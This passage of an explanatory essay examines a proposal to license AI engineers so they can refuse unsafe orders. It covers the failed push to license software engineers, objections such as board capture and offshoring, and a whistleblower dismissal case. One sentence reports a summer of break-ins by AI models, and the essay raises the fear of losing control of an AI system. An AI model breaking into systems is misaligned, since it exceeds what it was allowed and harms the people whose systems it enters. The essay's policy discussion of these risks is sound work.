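Under Sharma's system, an engineer could refuse an order by showing that it broke the profession's standards. She gives the example of Meta, which has released the weights of its models to the public. If the profession prohibited releasing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers do it. She told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that a profession would let engineers "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign". The profession's association would also protect its members.

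A licence would make a lawsuit over a dismissal much easier to win, though it would not automatically prevent the dismissal. A board's rules, issued under a statute and backed by the threat of losing a licence, would closely resemble the rule that protected Mariani and might also satisfy California's courts. *Preventing the Professional's Impossible Choice*, an article in a South Carolina law journal, proposes a similar test for accountants. Courts would treat their ethical code as public policy when breaking it can bring a suspension, a fine or the loss of a licence.

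### The attempt to license software engineers

Software engineers have already debated licensing, and the largest computing association, the ACM, opposed it. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The next year, the ACM's council decided that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's effort to define what software engineers should know had become tied to licensing.

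Supporters carried on without the ACM, and a national licensing exam for software engineers opened in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and it was last offered in 2019. Few programmers had reason to take the exam because almost no employer required the licence and most states let companies employ unlicensed engineers to work on their own products. Mittelstadt noted in 2019 that proposals to license computing professionals were not new and had seen "limited uptake".

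The failure is a strong argument against a voluntary licence but a weaker one against a mandatory licence. Under Sharma's proposal, engineers would need the licence to do their jobs, so they would have to take the exam. But she would have to overcome the ACM's 1999 objection, and companies would probably fight a mandatory licence much harder than they fought an optional exam.

No government appears to have begun licensing individual AI engineers by early December 2026. When Sharma restated her proposal in October, after a summer of break-ins by AI models, she called it "not a quick fix". She thought engineers first needed ways to meet, share information and learn from one another across companies. If she is right, a licence is years away, so engineers who want to refuse something now cannot rely on one.

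### Objections to licensing AI engineers

The ACM's old objection is still serious, because a licensing board can't test people on knowledge that nobody agrees on. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who supports treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, doubts that AI engineering is ready for such treatment. The field is young and has few agreed standards. Sharma replies that these are good reasons to create a profession, which would push the field to develop standards. In the meantime, courts would not punish an engineer for holding a minority view that responsible experts support.

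Her second point is reassuring for engineers who fear being sued, but it weakens the position of those who want to refuse. If responsible experts disagree about whether a lab can safely train a model, the manager who orders the training is also acting within the standards. A licence would best protect refusals where the profession had already agreed on a rule, such as never falsifying a safety test. It would give less protection in the hardest decisions at frontier labs, because experts disagree about them.

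Insiders could also control the board. Aaron Edlin and Rebecca Haw, legal scholars whom Sharma cites, have compared licensed occupations to cartels, which can keep out competitors and raise prices. A few companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so their staff might write the rules. Sharma would put lay people on the board, but they may struggle to challenge technical claims. She also argues that it is safer to license engineers than companies, because engineers can take their licences with them and start a competitor. That is a fair point, but an engineer with a licence still needs enormous computing power to train a frontier model.

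Companies might also move the work abroad. Sharma told Gosier that the United States would not slow down unless rival countries agreed to do the same, because China was producing comparably powerful models. Her licence has the same problem, since it would not bind an engineer in Beijing. A government could require a licensed engineer to approve every AI product sold in its country, wherever it was built. That would protect customers, but it would not stop a foreign lab from training a dangerous model for its own use.

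Finally, licensed professions have failed badly. Accountants had licences and detailed rules before the collapse of Enron, an energy company that hid its debts, and many doctors do not report dangerous colleagues even though licensing boards oversee them. In her history of accounting, Sharma partly answers this by describing a profession that raised its standards after each crisis. This is encouraging when failures are small enough to recover from, but less so for people who fear losing control of an AI system, because that failure may be permanent.

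A licence does not always protect an engineer who objects. In *Judges Versus Engineers*, Unger (2003) describes David Monts, a licensed electrical engineer at a public university in New Orleans. Monts objected when managers cut fire alarms and emergency exit lights from building plans to save money. The changes broke the state's building codes, and the law obliged him as a licensed engineer to speak out. The university dismissed him in 1996, saying that he was disruptive and slow, which his colleagues denied.

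Monts spent more than $140,000 on his lawsuit and never got a trial. The judge found no proof that the managers knew Monts had taken his complaints to the university's lawyers, and ruled that Louisiana had no public-policy exception anyway. Monts's supervisor later admitted in a draft statement that he had signed the dismissal letter only because his superiors ordered him to, but would not sign the statement because he feared for his reputation. A licensing law for AI engineers would therefore need to explicitly ban dismissing them for following the profession's standards, because otherwise their protection would depend on which state they worked in.
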